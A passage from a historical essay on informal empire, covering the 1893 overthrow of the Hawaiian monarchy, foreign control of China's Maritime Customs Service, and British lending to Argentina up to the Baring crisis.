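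Foreigners did not simply impose this division. La Croix notes that the historian Lilikalā Kameʻeleihiwa traced it to a king's traditional duty to redistribute land. In his own work with James Roumasset, La Croix puts more weight on the rising value of land for sugar.

### The constitution of 1887

By 1883, when the treaty's first term ended, planters had invested heavily in mills and irrigation that would be profitable only while the American market stayed open. La Croix and Grandy (1997), in *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade*, argue that the treaty gradually weakened Hawaii's bargaining position in this way. The treaty was also costing the United States customs revenue, which they estimate at $2.5 million in 1882, as cited in a student essay by Somerville. Washington demanded access to Pearl Harbor in return for renewal, and Kalākaua refused.

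The king's opponents in Honolulu had other complaints. In the U.S. Department of State's *Interview with Curtis J. Lyons*, Lyons, a government surveyor who sympathised with them, told Blount that Kalākaua had interfered with the legislature, meddled in Samoa and taken a large bribe from a Chinese bidder for an opium licence. Andrade, in *The Hawaiian Coinage Controversy*, thinks that hostility between classes and races had brought the kingdom to the verge of class warfare.

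A secret league had brought in guns from San Francisco. In the summer of 1887 a mass meeting of white residents demanded a new cabinet, while a volunteer rifle company turned out, supposedly to keep order. The new ministers produced a constitution within a week. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *July 6, 1887* quotes the Native Hawaiian historian Jonathan Osorio, who writes that a small committee of white men took the "hastily scripted constitution to the king and forced his signature". Hawaiians came to call it the Bayonet Constitution.

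| | Before 1887 | Under the 1887 constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | The king appointed and dismissed ministers | The king appointed ministers, but only the legislature could dismiss them |
| Upper house (the nobles) | The king appointed its members | Men with $3,000 in property or $600 a year elected them |
| American and European residents | They had to become subjects before they could vote | They could vote and keep their own nationality |
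| Native Hawaiians | They dominated elections to the lower house | They kept that vote but made up only about a quarter of the electorate for nobles |
| Asian residents | Naturalised subjects could vote | They lost the vote |

Lyons reported the reformers' defence that Hawaiians had lost nothing, because nobody had ever voted for nobles before. But he admitted that any thoughtful person among them could see that whites would dominate the new electorate. The upper house was now as large as the lower one, and Blount pointed out that the foreign party therefore needed only one seat in the lower house to control the legislature.

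The reformers also sought to influence elections to the lower house. Plantation overseers took Portuguese labourers from the cane fields to swear an oath to the constitution, and then to the polls. The chief justice, Albert Judd, said that the aim was "to balance the native vote with the Portuguese vote". People could now vote without being Hawaiian subjects. According to Blount's figures, 2,091 of the 3,715 registered voters of American and European origin were Portuguese, and only eight of those 2,091 had become subjects. *Dismembering Lahui* (Osorio 2002), a history of how Western law affected Hawaiian national identity, ends with this constitution. *Lāhui* means a people or nation in Hawaiian.

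A pro-American government won the election that September, and in October the king signed a renewal of the treaty, which gave the United States access to Pearl Harbor for as long as the treaty lasted. American residents and their allies had already taken away his power to refuse, so Washington had not needed to remove him.

In July 1889 a group of Hawaiians tried and failed to overturn the new constitution by force. An American diplomat remarked that Native Hawaiians found it hard to see any difference in principle between this rising and the one of 1887. He added, in a dispatch published by the U.S. Department of State, that several American residents welcomed repeated upheavals because they hoped the United States would have to annex the islands. Reports of disorder from such residents are poor evidence that the government was failing, since they had a reason to exaggerate the disorder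 or even cause it.

### Free sugar for everyone

In 1890 the McKinley Tariff removed the Hawaiian planters' advantage without changing the treaty. It admitted raw sugar from every country free of duty and compensated American growers with two cents a pound from the Treasury. Hawaiian sugar still came in free, but so did sugar from Cuba and Java, and Hawaiian planters could no longer sell at an American price raised by the duty on other foreign sugar.

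Taussig repeats a report that the price of sugar in Hawaii fell in a single day from $100 to $60 a ton, or from five cents a pound to three. A Louisiana planter who sold at three cents still received five, because the Treasury paid the other two. Hawaii's merchandise exports fell from $13 million in 1890 to $8 million in 1892.

Castle (1999), in *U.S. Commercial Policy and Hawai'i, 1890–1894*, writes that by the summer of 1892 sugar was selling for less than it cost to produce, and that land values and bank deposits had dropped. Taussig thought that planters mainly had to give up their extravagances. Output stayed near 300 million pounds a year, which partly supports his view, although planters with cane in the ground would probably have harvested it for a while even at a loss.

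La Croix and Grandy say that the United States acted opportunistically when it passed the tariff. Castle finds that Congress hardly thought about Hawaii. William McKinley, the congressman who introduced the bill, had promised cheaper sugar to western voters, while Secretary of State James Blaine wanted to use access to the American sugar market to win trade concessions from Latin America. These accounts are compatible, because Congress could ignore Hawaii once the kingdom had become too dependent on the treaty to threaten to leave it.

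In 1891 Blaine began talks with Henry Carter, by then Hawaii's minister in Washington, and offered an equal bounty for Hawaiian sugar. In return he wanted a permanent naval station at Pearl Harbor, notice of any treaty Hawaii planned with another power, and the right to land troops to restore order. These terms would have made Hawaii close to a protectorate. Kalākaua had died that January, and his sister and successor, Liliʻuokalani, rejected them all without breaking any existing agreement.

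### The overthrow, 14 to 17 January 1893

The queen also inherited a constitution that most of her people disliked. Many of them petitioned for a lower property qualification, and she later said that 6,500 of the kingdom's 9,500 registered voters had signed. In the legislature elected in 1892, 21 Liberals wanted the monarch to appoint nobles again, nine National Reform members wanted looser voting qualifications, and 14 Reform members opposed both. No party had a majority, and cabinet after cabinet fell. A legal amendment to the constitution required the consent of two successive legislatures.

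On 12 January 1893 the legislature voted 25 to 16 to remove a Reform cabinet that businessmen trusted. The queen then signed bills licensing a lottery and opium sales, which further alarmed the businessmen.

On Saturday, January 14, 1893, Queen Liliʻuokalani closed the legislative session at noon and prepared to proclaim a new constitution. The text, in Aha Aloha Aina's *Draft Constitution of January 14, 1893* (2016), would have annulled the 1887 constitution and restored much of the monarch's lost power. It cited the people's "almost universal desire" for a change. About thirty members of the Hui Kālaiʻāina, a Hawaiian political society, came to the palace in formal dress for the proclamation. But the ministers refused to sign and fled to the Government Building, reportedly because they feared arrest. Lyons, who was watching, saw the society file out at about three o'clock, its leader throwing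 out his hands to show that they had failed. The queen announced that she had postponed her plan.

Late that afternoon her opponents formed a thirteen-man Committee of Safety. The cruiser USS *Boston* had returned that morning from a practice cruise with the American minister, John Stevens, on board.

On Sunday Lyons met a prominent citizen who said that many people were coming round to annexation. Lyons had quietly favoured it for years. Two weeks earlier he had suggested it to Chief Justice Judd, who shook his head.

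On Monday the queen issued a statement disavowing what she had done on Saturday. Her supporters and opponents held rival mass meetings. The opponents crowded into the armoury and voted to back whatever steps the committee took, though no speaker openly called for annexation or her removal. At about five o'clock, 162 sailors and marines landed from the *Boston*. Trousseau, a doctor who had been in the centre of town shortly before, later told Blount that people in the crowd already knew when the troops would land.

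On the 17th the committee's men went to the Government Building, close to the American troops, and read a proclamation ending the monarchy. They set up a Provisional Government under Sanford Dole, a judge, to run the islands until it could agree terms of union with the United States. Stevens recognised it the same day.

The queen had nearly 500 soldiers but did not fight. She yielded under protest to the United States rather than to the committee, appealing to Washington against its own men on the spot. According to Blount's report, she was encouraged by a precedent from 1843, when a British naval officer forced the king to cede the islands and the government in London gave them back. One of her advisers reminded her of this, and a representative of the new government told her that Washington would hear her case.

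### Two reports and a refusal

Half of the Provisional Government's fourteen-member advisory council had never become Hawaiian subjects. The government's commissioners soon signed an annexation treaty in Washington, and President Benjamin Harrison sent it to the Senate. Grover Cleveland, who succeeded Harrison in March 1893, withdrew the treaty and appointed James Blount, a former congressman from Georgia, as special commissioner.

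In his July report to the secretary of state, *Mr. Blount to Mr. Gresham*, Blount blamed Stevens and the landing for the queen's fall and found that most people in the islands opposed annexation. Some of the best evidence for this opposition came from Lyons, an annexationist who nevertheless thought that even the voters who qualified under the 1887 constitution would reject the Provisional Government in a secret ballot.

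The Senate's Foreign Relations Committee then held its own inquiry under John Morgan, an Alabama senator who supported annexation. In its report of February 1894, the committee cleared Stevens and blamed the queen. It said that events in Honolulu had put American lives in danger and produced a "complete paralysis of executive government" (text from the Distant Reader website).

The danger seemed real to people at the time. Lyons told his wife on Monday morning that there might be a riot and that it would be wise to land the *Boston*'s men. But the claim that the government was paralysed is unconvincing. That same morning, a cabinet minister sent a messenger to the survey office to take down the staff's names and order them to report to the police station if trouble broke out. The government had more soldiers than the Americans had landed, and the queen had already given up her plan.

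The two inquiries also concentrated on different questions. Morgan's committee could be right that a cautious diplomat would have landed troops, and Blount could still be right that the landing decided who won. A century later the Senate sided with Blount. The Senate Committee on Indian Affairs considered a resolution apologising to Native Hawaiians in *Acknowledging the 100th Anniversary of the January 17, 1893 Overthrow* (1993), and Congress passed the resolution that year.

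In a message to Congress on December 18, 1893, Cleveland called Hawaii "a feeble but friendly state" and argued that the United States should repair the wrong. The next day the American minister in Honolulu asked Dole's government to restore the queen. Dole refused, although his government owed its existence at least partly to American sailors. In a reply that the U.S. Department of State published, he told Washington to stay out, quoting President Andrew Jackson's statement that the United States avoided all interference in other nations' internal disputes. Cleveland was unwilling to use force against Dole's government, so it stayed in power.

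### The Republic and the petitions

With annexation blocked, Dole and his colleagues turned the islands into a republic in July 1894. While they were planning its constitution, Dole wrote in a letter that many "natives" and Portuguese were ignorant of the principles of government and that their votes would be "a menace to good government". Civil Beat's *Hacking Hawaii's First Republican Constitution* (2018) quotes the letter and describes his solution, which was to make it easy to vote for the lower house and hard to vote for the upper. Dole wanted to restrict voting by both groups, although the reformers of 1887 had brought in Portuguese voters to outnumber Hawaiians.

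Hawaiians organised against the new government, and in 1893 they founded the Hui Hawaii Aloha Aina, or Hawaiian Patriotic League, whose Hawaiian name refers to love of the land. Its constitution (Nupepa, *Constitution of the Hawaiian Patriotic League, in English, 1893*, 2014) committed it to "peaceably guarding our Civil Rights". Its memorial to Blount (U.S. Department of State, *Statement of the Hawaiian Patriotic League*) called the argument that Hawaiians could not govern themselves "flimsy and false". The literacy figures in Blount's report help their case: in 1890, 27,901 of the 40,622 Native Hawaiians could read and write, a rate that Blount thought few European countries could match.

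McKinley became president in March 1897 and signed a new annexation treaty that June. The League and the Hui Kālaiʻāina gathered petitions against it. The League's petitions alone had more than 21,000 names, when there were about 40,000 Native Hawaiians, including children. Hawaiian delegates took the petitions to Washington, and the treaty's supporters could not get the two-thirds majority they needed in the Senate.

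The United States went to war with Spain in April 1898, and fighting in the Philippines made a port halfway across the Pacific more valuable. In July, without a vote by the people of Hawaii, Congress annexed the islands by joint resolution, which needed only a simple majority in each house.

### Sugar, suffrage and the navy

The McKinley Tariff is the most familiar explanation of the overthrow. Taussig thought the movement was rooted in the wish to regain the old profits, and Castle writes that many planters who had opposed annexation came to see it as the only remedy. But Lyons recalled that planters generally still opposed annexation before the crisis. They expected American law to end contract labour and American tariffs to raise some of their costs. They also doubted that the sugar bounty would last or that the United States would accept the islands.

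The dates only partly fit the tariff explanation. White residents first took power by force in 1887, when sugar was booming, although planters wanted the treaty renewed. The Republic kept seeking annexation after 1894, when Congress put a duty back on foreign sugar and restored Hawaii's advantage. Planters still had reason to worry, because either government could now cancel the treaty with a year's notice. La Croix and Grandy conclude that the politics of the treaty "contributed significantly" to the overthrow, which seems about right. The tariff made the business community poorer and more willing to listen to annexationists, but it does not explain why the crisis came in a particular week in January.

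The struggle over the constitution explains the overthrow better than the price of sugar does. In Robinson's terms, the queen needed a local bargain with two groups, and she could not satisfy both. Most of her subjects wanted more political power, while the white minority relied on the property qualification to keep control of the upper house. A hostile writer, in a passage reproduced by the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library, accused her of a "breach of faith with one portion of her subjects". She had sworn to uphold the 1887 constitution, but the people who complained had imposed it with guns and never put it to a vote. Who could vote, which was largely a question of race, mattered in 1887, 1893 and 1894, even though the price of sugar was high in the first of those years, low in the second and recovering in the third.

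United States policy shifted toward annexation because the presidency changed hands, and the war with Spain then helped the policy get through Congress. McKinley had signed his annexation treaty ten months before the war began. Neither sugar nor suffrage explains the shift. Naval strategy explains part of it, since the navy's rights at Pearl Harbor would have ended with the reciprocity treaty and annexation made them more secure. However, the navy had held those rights since 1887 and, according to Taussig, built nothing there while the treaty lasted.

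Hawaii fits Robinson's theory badly. The monarchy kept the terms of the 1875 treaty, and a decision in Washington ended the main benefit it received in return. The settlers, whom Robinson considered ideal collaborators, did not fail the United States either. They delivered Pearl Harbor, open trade and a friendly government. Cleveland's refusal to annex fits the theory, since influence was working and rule would have brought extra burdens. But the annexation of 1898 contradicts it, because the United States took over a country whose government was still delivering what it wanted.

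Robinson's theory mostly treats a takeover as something that happens to a collaborator, but Dole's government asked for annexation because it expected to be better off. Most Hawaiians had never consented to its rule, so it had little local support to lose by giving up independence, and American sovereignty would protect it from the majority. Congress ended contract labour in 1900, as the planters had feared, but by then their sugar was permanently inside the American tariff barrier, and production more than tripled over the next thirty years.

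## The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854 to 1950

China, unlike Hawaii, was not annexed. When its imperial government collapsed in 1911, owing large sums to foreign creditors, Britain was the leading foreign power there but did not take over the country. Instead, the British head of the Maritime Customs Service, a Chinese government department, took charge of the duties on China's foreign trade. Foreigners headed the service from the 1850s until 1950.

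### Three inspectors for Shanghai

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, lost a war with Britain in 1842 and had to open Shanghai and four other ports to foreign trade. Treaties set the duties, and Chinese officials collected them. Foreign merchants complained that the collectors were arbitrary and corrupt, but an account quoted in Brunero's *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China* also blames the traders.

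In 1853, during the Taiping Rebellion, a secret society called the Small Swords captured the walled Chinese city at Shanghai and drove out the customs collectors. According to Horowitz, in *The Chinese Maritime Customs Service, 1854–1949*, foreign diplomats feared that the treaty arrangements might break down if nobody taxed the trade. On 29 June 1854 the British, American and French consuls agreed with the taotai, the senior Chinese official in the district, that each consul would nominate an inspector of customs and the taotai would appoint him. Brunero thinks the taotai's role was token because the consuls picked the men. But the inspectors assessed Chinese taxes on Chinese authority, and local officials kept them on after the rebels had gone.

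In 1859 the imperial commissioner at Shanghai made Horatio Nelson Lay, a former British vice-consul, Inspector General of Customs. Lay extended the system to Guangzhou (Canton) that October, while British and French troops occupied the city. When the war ended in 1860, the dynasty's new foreign office, the Zongli Yamen, chose to keep the system, although it had developed under foreign military pressure, and soon opened customs houses in the other treaty ports.

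The Zongli Yamen approved Lay's plan to buy steam gunboats in Britain for use against the Taiping rebels. Lay hired a British naval captain, Sherard Osborn, on terms that let Osborn ignore any order, even one from the emperor, unless it came through Lay. Prince Gong, who led the Zongli Yamen, objected that China would have spent millions "without obtaining an atom of power". The government dismissed Lay in November 1863, and the foreign powers accepted its right to do so. Lay's deputy, Robert Hart, succeeded him and held the post until his death in 1911, although he left China for good in 1908.

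### How the customs worked under Hart

Hart told his staff in 1864 that they belonged to "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". He answered to the Zongli Yamen, and everyone else in the service answered to him. A commissioner ran each port alongside a Chinese superintendent, and Hart advised commissioners to stay in the background.

When a foreign ship arrived, the outdoor staff searched it and examined the cargo. The indoor staff checked the merchant's papers and worked out the duty, which the treaties held to about 5 percent of the value of the goods. The merchant then paid a Chinese customs bank, so Hart's officers never held the money. They reported their assessments to Beijing, so the central government knew how much each port should have received. Horowitz writes that this gave it more control over the customs than over its other taxes.

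That control over the ports probably explains why a dynasty under heavy foreign pressure wanted a department run by foreigners. The arrangement reversed the usual direction of Robinson's bargain, since the court relied on outsiders to get its revenue out of its own provinces. The money paid for much of the dynasty's military and industrial modernisation and secured the loans that funded a campaign to reconquer Xinjiang from Muslim rebels.

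Hans van de Ven's history *Breaking with the Past* estimates that the Customs Service delivered between a third and a half of the revenue that China's central authorities collected. It also built lighthouses, managed harbours, surveyed the coast and funded the college that trained Chinese diplomats. Its statistical department in Shanghai published reports on trade, medicine and the weather. The service ran the national post office from 1896 to 1911. Hart bought a gunboat for the court, and his London agent, James Campbell, took part in negotiations with France.

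The service had 735 foreign and 3,471 Chinese employees in 1895, and 1,387 foreign and 12,389 Chinese in 1907, when it also ran the post office. Chinese staff rarely rose above clerk in the indoor branch, which supplied the commissioners. In 1864 five of the twelve commissioners were British, three American, three French and one German. Hart kept some balance between nationalities so that the service would not look like an arm of Britain. But he favoured his relatives, promoting his brother, his brother-in-law and his nephew Frederick Maze. Under the treaties, foreign employees answered only to their own countries' courts, so the Chinese state could dismiss a foreign officer but not try him.

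### From assessing the duties to holding them

China lost a war with Japan in 1895 and had to borrow abroad to pay the indemnity. Three loans between 1895 and 1898 totalled nearly £48 million, all secured on customs revenue. In 1900 the Boxer Rebellion, a popular rising against foreigners, led eight powers to send troops to Beijing. The settlement of 1901 imposed a further indemnity, also secured on customs revenue. Foreign governments now had a direct financial interest in how well Hart's officers did their work. The British minister in Beijing obtained a promise that the next Inspector General would be British.

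Meanwhile, the court was trying to tighten its own control. Officials complained that Hart had made no serious effort in forty years to bring Chinese into the indoor staff. In 1906 they moved the service from the foreign ministry to a new and less prestigious Bureau of Revenue. Foreign diplomats protested, but the government did not give way. If the dynasty had survived, it might well have gradually taken over management of the customs.

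Hart died in September 1911. On 10 October a revolt in Wuchang began the revolution that ended the dynasty, and many ports were soon in provinces that had declared independence. Officials fled, and the customs banks might have paid local rebels instead of foreign bondholders. Francis Aglen, Hart's successor, worked out with the foreign representatives that the service would remain a single organisation whatever happened in the provinces, and would collect the duties itself. The desperate government in Beijing supported the plan.

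From then on, each commissioner collected the money, kept his running costs and sent the rest to the Inspector General's account, weekly from the larger ports. The funds first went into three foreign banks (British, German and Russian), and eventually all went into the British-owned Hongkong and Shanghai Bank. Aglen used them to pay China's foreign creditors and then released any surplus to Beijing. The government could no longer delay a payment or default to meet another need.

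In 1922 Aglen called the result an unofficial *caisse de la dette*, after the creditors' commission in Cairo. Unlike the Cairo commissioners, who openly represented the creditors, Aglen was still a Chinese official. He thought the service had since gone further and become an *imperium in imperio*, a state within a state, which ultimately depended on the foreign powers.

Its control was narrow but politically important. Aglen continued to report to whichever government held Beijing, and helped the first president, Yuan Shikai, with interim finance while Yuan turned the republic into a dictatorship. After Yuan died in 1916, rival generals fought for the capital and with it the customs surplus. Sun Yat-sen, who led the Nationalist Party in the south, demanded a share of the Guangzhou revenue in 1923 and threatened to seize it. Britain encouraged several other powers to join it in sending warships,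 and Sun got none of the revenue.

### The Chinese government takes back control

A conflict with Beijing, the government Aglen had been supporting, ended his career. By early 1927 the generals there wanted extra loans from him and ordered him to collect new surtaxes at every port. He resisted, and later said he was trying to prevent a disruption of the service. Beijing no longer controlled the south, so the order could well have split the customs between rival governments.

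Aglen was confident of his position. "No money that I control can be got without my signature," he had written. He went to Shanghai to talk to bankers and ignored repeated requests from Miles Lampson, the British minister in Beijing, to return. The government dismissed him on 1 February. Aglen had expected the Shanghai bankers to demand his reinstatement, but they did not. Lampson and the other diplomats protested without success, and nobody sent warships. Lampson reflected that in the old days one could have "mobilized the fleet", but Britain had announced a more conciliatory policy towards the Nationalists six weeks before the dismissal.

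Aglen had chosen Arthur Edwardes as his successor, and the British and Japanese governments backed the choice. But the Nationalists, who captured Beijing in 1928, remembered Edwardes as an opponent from his time as commissioner in Guangzhou. They preferred Maze, the commissioner at Shanghai, who had worked with them. In October 1928 they recognised Edwardes as acting head, but made Maze his deputy and barred Edwardes from punishing him. Edwardes then asked the finance minister for authority to send Maze on leave and retire him. The Foreign Office was negotiating a tariff treaty at the time and did not want to risk it. Edwardes resigned on 31 December. When Maze took office in January, he swore obedience to the Nationalist Party, which scandalised the English-language press in Shanghai.

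Under agreements with the United States, Britain and other powers, China began to set its own tariff on 1 February 1929. Import duties rose from 72 million Chinese dollars in 1928 to 167 million in 1929, and total customs revenue rose from 128 million to 238 million. Such a large increase in one year suggests that the treaty tariff had been costing the Chinese government a great deal, though some of the increase may have come from a recovery in trade.

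According to finance ministry figures, customs revenue made up between 41 and 54 percent of the government's receipts, including borrowed money, from 1929 to 1934. Without borrowing, the share was roughly 54 to 67 percent, so the Nationalists had good reason to keep the service running smoothly. Under Maze, Chinese staff began to rise to senior posts, and he later said he had prevented new foreign appointments from 1930. Even Lampson, who had fought Maze's promotion, admitted that the service was in better condition than he had dared to hope.

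Foreign control weakened further as Japan invaded. Japan's client state in Manchuria seized the customs houses there in 1932. After full-scale war began in 1937, Japan demanded the revenue of the ports it occupied, and Britain agreed that the money should go into a Japanese bank as long as foreign loans were still paid. The Chinese government rejected this arrangement, which left Maze trying to satisfy three governments. Japanese forces seized the remaining offices in occupied China in December 1941 and imprisoned Maze the following March. After his release he went to the Nationalists' wartime capital, Chongqing, and resigned in May 1943. Britain gave up its treaty privileges in China the same year.

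The government chose an American, Lester Knox Little, to succeed him. Little tried to rebuild the service after the war but failed because of inflation and civil war. Many former officers also declined to return. When the Communists won in 1949, part of the service moved to Taiwan. Little, the last foreign Inspector General, held office until 1950.

### Whose agent was the service?

Historians disagree about how to describe a Chinese department with British managers. John King Fairbank, an American historian of China, called the arrangement "synarchy", or joint administration, and pointed out that earlier dynasties had also brought foreigners into government. Bickers (2006) notes in *Purloined letters* that Fairbank's best-known book on the treaty ports culminates in the Shanghai agreement of 1854. Synarchy is quite a good description of the 1860s, when the court could dismiss Lay and assign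 work to Hart, but a much less convincing one of the period after 1911.

Introducing his book for its publisher, van de Ven argues that the service "helped keep China together at key critical moments" and was one of the routes to the modern Chinese nation-state. After 1911, the customs remained a national institution while almost everything else broke up, which supports his argument. The Nationalists inherited a working revenue department, which allowed them to issue more than two billion dollars of domestic loans between 1928 and 1933. But Aglen had kept the service whole largely because foreign bondholders needed a single reliable source of payment, and any benefit to a future Chinese government was mostly incidental.

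Bickers was more critical in an earlier book, *Britain in China*. Brunero reports that Bickers treated the service as part of Britain's informal empire and found an imperial outlook among British settlers in the treaty ports. The service's staffing supports this view. Hart could argue in the 1860s that few Chinese had the necessary languages and education, but Horowitz writes that this was plainly untrue by the 1910s, when Aglen still would not promote Chinese to positions of authority.

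Brunero is closer to Bickers than to van de Ven. She calls the service an essentially imperial institution and compares its staff to the Indian Civil Service. But she also says the British government gradually lost interest in it, while Maze went on calling it an unofficial outpost of the British Empire. Her sources are in English, as she says, so they mostly show how the British saw the service. Maze's phrase also needs some caution, because he was writing to British correspondents whose support he wanted, and he had sworn obedience to the Nationalists.

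Control of the service seems best judged issue by issue. Chinese governments dismissed two Inspectors General and appointed a third against British wishes, so they kept the final say over who ran it. Treaties set the tariff until 1929, and creditors had first claim on the revenue from 1911. London had influence over all of this but could not rely on obedience, as Lampson discovered when Aglen stayed in Shanghai. Before 1911 the service was mainly the dynasty's agent, working under treaties the dynasty had not freely chosen. Under Aglen it worked first for the bondholders, and Maze then made it useful to the government again, now under the Nationalists.

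### Osterhammel's criteria for informal empire

In *Semi-Colonialism and Informal Empire in Twentieth-Century China*, Osterhammel proposed a stricter way to decide such questions. He listed ten features of a pure case of informal empire and suggested that historians measure how closely a real relationship approaches it. His evidence and that of Brunero and Horowitz allow a rough comparison for China from 1911 to 1931, although he did not check China against each feature himself.

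| Feature of informal empire | China, 1911 to 1931 |
|---|---|
| The stronger country exploits a difference in power | Yes, through treaties that followed military defeats |
| It avoids direct rule but can veto domestic policies that harm its interests | It stopped Sun in 1923 but could not save Aglen in 1927 |
| It sets the broad lines of the weaker country's foreign policy | Weak, as China conducted its own foreign affairs |
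| It keeps forces there or influences the local army | Foreign warships on the rivers and troops in the capital |
| Its citizens have a substantial business presence | Banks, shipping lines, mills and mines |
| Foreigners dominate the fastest-growing parts of the economy | Partly, since Chinese firms competed in banking, cigarettes and machinery |
| Foreign banks control much of the public finances | Yes, especially through the customs |
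| The weaker country receives more capital than it sends out | It took in loans and investment, but debt payments drained money away |
| Local rulers and merchants collaborate, and the stronger country may back one contender for power | Yes, as with Aglen's help for Yuan |
| Collaborators share some of the stronger country's outlook | Partly, as modern elites took up Western ideas but kept their own language and culture |

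The seventh feature is where the customs matters most, because moving the duties into foreign banks made Chinese governments much easier to discipline.

Osterhammel regarded the two decades from 1911 to 1931 as the high point of informal foreign influence in China, but that influence probably peaked well before 1931, perhaps between Yuan's death and the naval demonstration of 1923. His dates fit the finances better than the politics. By 1929 China had dismissed Aglen, rejected his chosen successor and recovered its tariff, and the powers had not used force to prevent any of it. Osterhammel also dated the decline of gunboat diplomacy to the early 1920s.

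He also stressed that several powers' informal empires overlapped inside an undivided China. Under most-favoured-nation clauses, a privilege that China granted to one treaty power went to the others as well, and foreign bankers lent through joint groups. Chinese governments had some room to bargain. They could threaten to resist to get better terms, though how far this worked depended on the gap in power and on whether anyone else would lend to them. They also had to consider how much support they would lose at home by making a deal with foreigners, especially once mass nationalism grew after 1919.

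### Why Britain did not annex China

After the Qing fell, foreign control of China's customs deepened, but the state remained legally sovereign. Britain did not occupy China, although the collapse was a larger breakdown than the mutiny in Egypt and would have led to occupation if failed influence simply led to takeover. Britain had already annexed Hong Kong and could have tried to occupy more ports, but it had several reasons not to go further.

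One reason was that the creditors could get what they wanted much more cheaply through the customs service. An occupying army would have had to hold an enormous country and then collect taxes in it. The customs service already had offices in the ports, capable staff and a head whom the creditors trusted, and it paid its own costs out of the duties. The powers had made a similar choice in 1901, when they had troops in Beijing but took an indemnity and left the dynasty in place to pay it.

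Other powers were a further obstacle. Gallagher and Robinson's conditions included how freely rivals let Britain act, and in China they left it little freedom. British trade supplied 55 percent of the customs revenue at Shanghai in 1912, but by 1918 its share had fallen to 31 percent and Japan's had reached 45 percent. If Britain had annexed a province, its rivals would probably have taken others and could have closed them to British goods. Partition would also have broken up the customs, whose single national revenue secured everybody's loans. According to Osterhammel, Hobson predicted in 1902 that financiers of several countries would exploit China together while it stayed formally sovereign.

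The service also kept paying foreign loans and the Boxer indemnity ahead of other claims, so bondholders could get their money even in years when no government ruled the whole country. Without a default on the customs loans, they lacked that reason to call for troops. This differs from an ordinary case of successful collaboration because the Chinese government itself had failed, while the foreign-run department was separate enough from it to keep working.

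All of these reasons applied at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Darwin's view that Britain settled for influence where it could get nothing more also fits China, since rivals would probably have prevented annexation even if Britain had wanted it.

The customs service could not protect China from Japan, whose army seized Manchuria in 1931 although the customs houses there were still working and foreign loans were still being serviced. Reliable customs revenue gave creditors a reason to leave China's government in place, but it did not deter an army that wanted the territory itself. By then the other powers were not willing to fight for the customs, and Britain made only a hesitant, unofficial protest over the loss of the Manchurian offices in 1932.

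## Argentina: British influence without annexation

China's creditors had a foreign-run customs service to protect their income. In Argentina, local officials collected the duties, and the government stopped paying its foreign lenders twice in the nineteenth century. Neither default led to a British takeover.

### An invasion, a loan and a blockade

British troops seized Buenos Aires from Spain in 1806, but local militia drove them out within two months and defeated a larger British force the next year. British governments then turned from conquest to trade. In 1824 the foreign secretary, George Canning, decided to recognise the new Latin American republics. In a letter that Gallagher and Robinson quote, he wrote that Spanish America was free and "if we do not mismanage our affairs sadly she is English". Barings, a London merchant bank, floated the first public loans for Buenos Aires in 1824–5.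 The loans soon went into default and stayed there until 1857, according to *The Baring Crisis in a Mexican Mirror*.

Britain did use force in the 1840s, though not to collect the debt. Juan Manuel de Rosas, who ruled Buenos Aires for most of 1829–52, was trying to control Montevideo, across the estuary, and had closed the rivers to foreign ships. In 1845 Britain and France blockaded Buenos Aires and sent warships up the Paraná. The ships fought past Rosas's guns at Vuelta de Obligado that November and escorted merchant ships inland, but they could not hold the river or make him give way. The blockade also stopped British merchants in the port from trading. Britain lifted it in 1847, and in a treaty of 1849 accepted that Argentina controlled navigation on the Paraná.

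Gallagher and Robinson thought that the pull of British trade did more than the interventions to remove Rosas. This is partly right. Justo José de Urquiza, who defeated Rosas in 1852, governed an upriver province that wanted to trade abroad without going through Buenos Aires. But Brazilian troops fought beside Urquiza, so trade was not the only cause of Rosas's fall.

Rosas refused to cooperate while his army was still sound, and Britain tried coercion, then gave up. This fits Darwin's view that Britain often lacked the power to get more than influence, and in these years it had little influence either.

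### Railways, and debts in gold

Lending resumed in the 1860s and grew very large in the 1880s. President Julio Roca borrowed to build railways that opened the interior to commercial farming and strengthened the central government's control of the country. Mitchener and Weidenmier (2007), in *The Baring Crisis and the Great Latin American Meltdown of the 1890s*, estimate that Argentina took about 11 percent of new issues on the London market between 1884 and 1890. Roca's successor and brother-in-law, Miguel Juárez Celman, sold two important state railways to British investors, supposedly to reduce the debt, but his government kept borrowing through the banks.

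Lenders had already tried to restrain Argentina's borrowing. When the government ran short of money in 1885, seven banks arranged a loan secured on the customs duties and made it promise not to borrow again without their permission. According to *Crying on Lombard Street* (Flores Zendejas 2012), the banks could not enforce the promise, and nine more banks soon entered the business at the invitation of provincial and city governments. Although the customs duties secured their loan, the seven banks had nobody in the customs houses, unlike the commissioners in Cairo.

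Argentina's main weakness was that it owed gold or sterling but collected much of its revenue in paper pesos. An 1887 law made this worse by letting banks issue paper notes if they bought government gold bonds of the same value. Many banks borrowed in Europe to buy the bonds. The notes could not be exchanged for gold, so the country was taking on gold debts to print more paper. According to *A Monetary and Financial Wreck* (della Paolera and Taylor 2001), a gold peso cost 2.33 paper pesos at the end of 1889 and 4.03 by the third quarter of 1891. Even without new borrowing, an interest payment fixed in gold therefore took 73 percent more paper pesos.

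### How Barings nearly failed

Barings got into trouble after promoting a private company that took over the Buenos Aires water and sewage system. Barings could not sell all the company's securities to investors and was left holding them while its own debts were falling due. *The Baring Crisis Revisited* (Ferns, 1992) corrects the many accounts, including Ferns's own earlier book, that attribute the trouble to a government loan for the waterworks.

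In November 1890 Barings told the Bank of England that it could not meet its obligations. The Baring Archive's *Agents in Argentina* records that an inquiry found the firm's assets would cover its debts if it had time to sell them, but that it needed at least £8 million in the meantime. The Bank estimated that about a third of the firm's portfolio was Argentine. It persuaded other London banks to guarantee Barings' debts, advanced the money and wound up the old firm over several years. The partners resigned, and a new company took over the business.

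The rescue spared Britain most of the damage, but Argentina's output fell by 11 percent between 1890 and 1891. Argentina also defaulted on nearly £48 million, which Mitchener and Weidenmier put at almost 60 percent of all the debt defaulted on in the 1890s.

### The creditors or the banks

The crisis in Buenos Aires had begun months earlier. In the first quarter of 1890, depositors began withdrawing money from the two big official banks, which had lent heavily to the national and provincial governments. In 1889 the provincial bank had held cash worth only about 6 percent of its deposits, while private banks averaged 34 percent. The government printed notes for the official banks to pay out, which lowered the peso's value and made the foreign debt more expensive.

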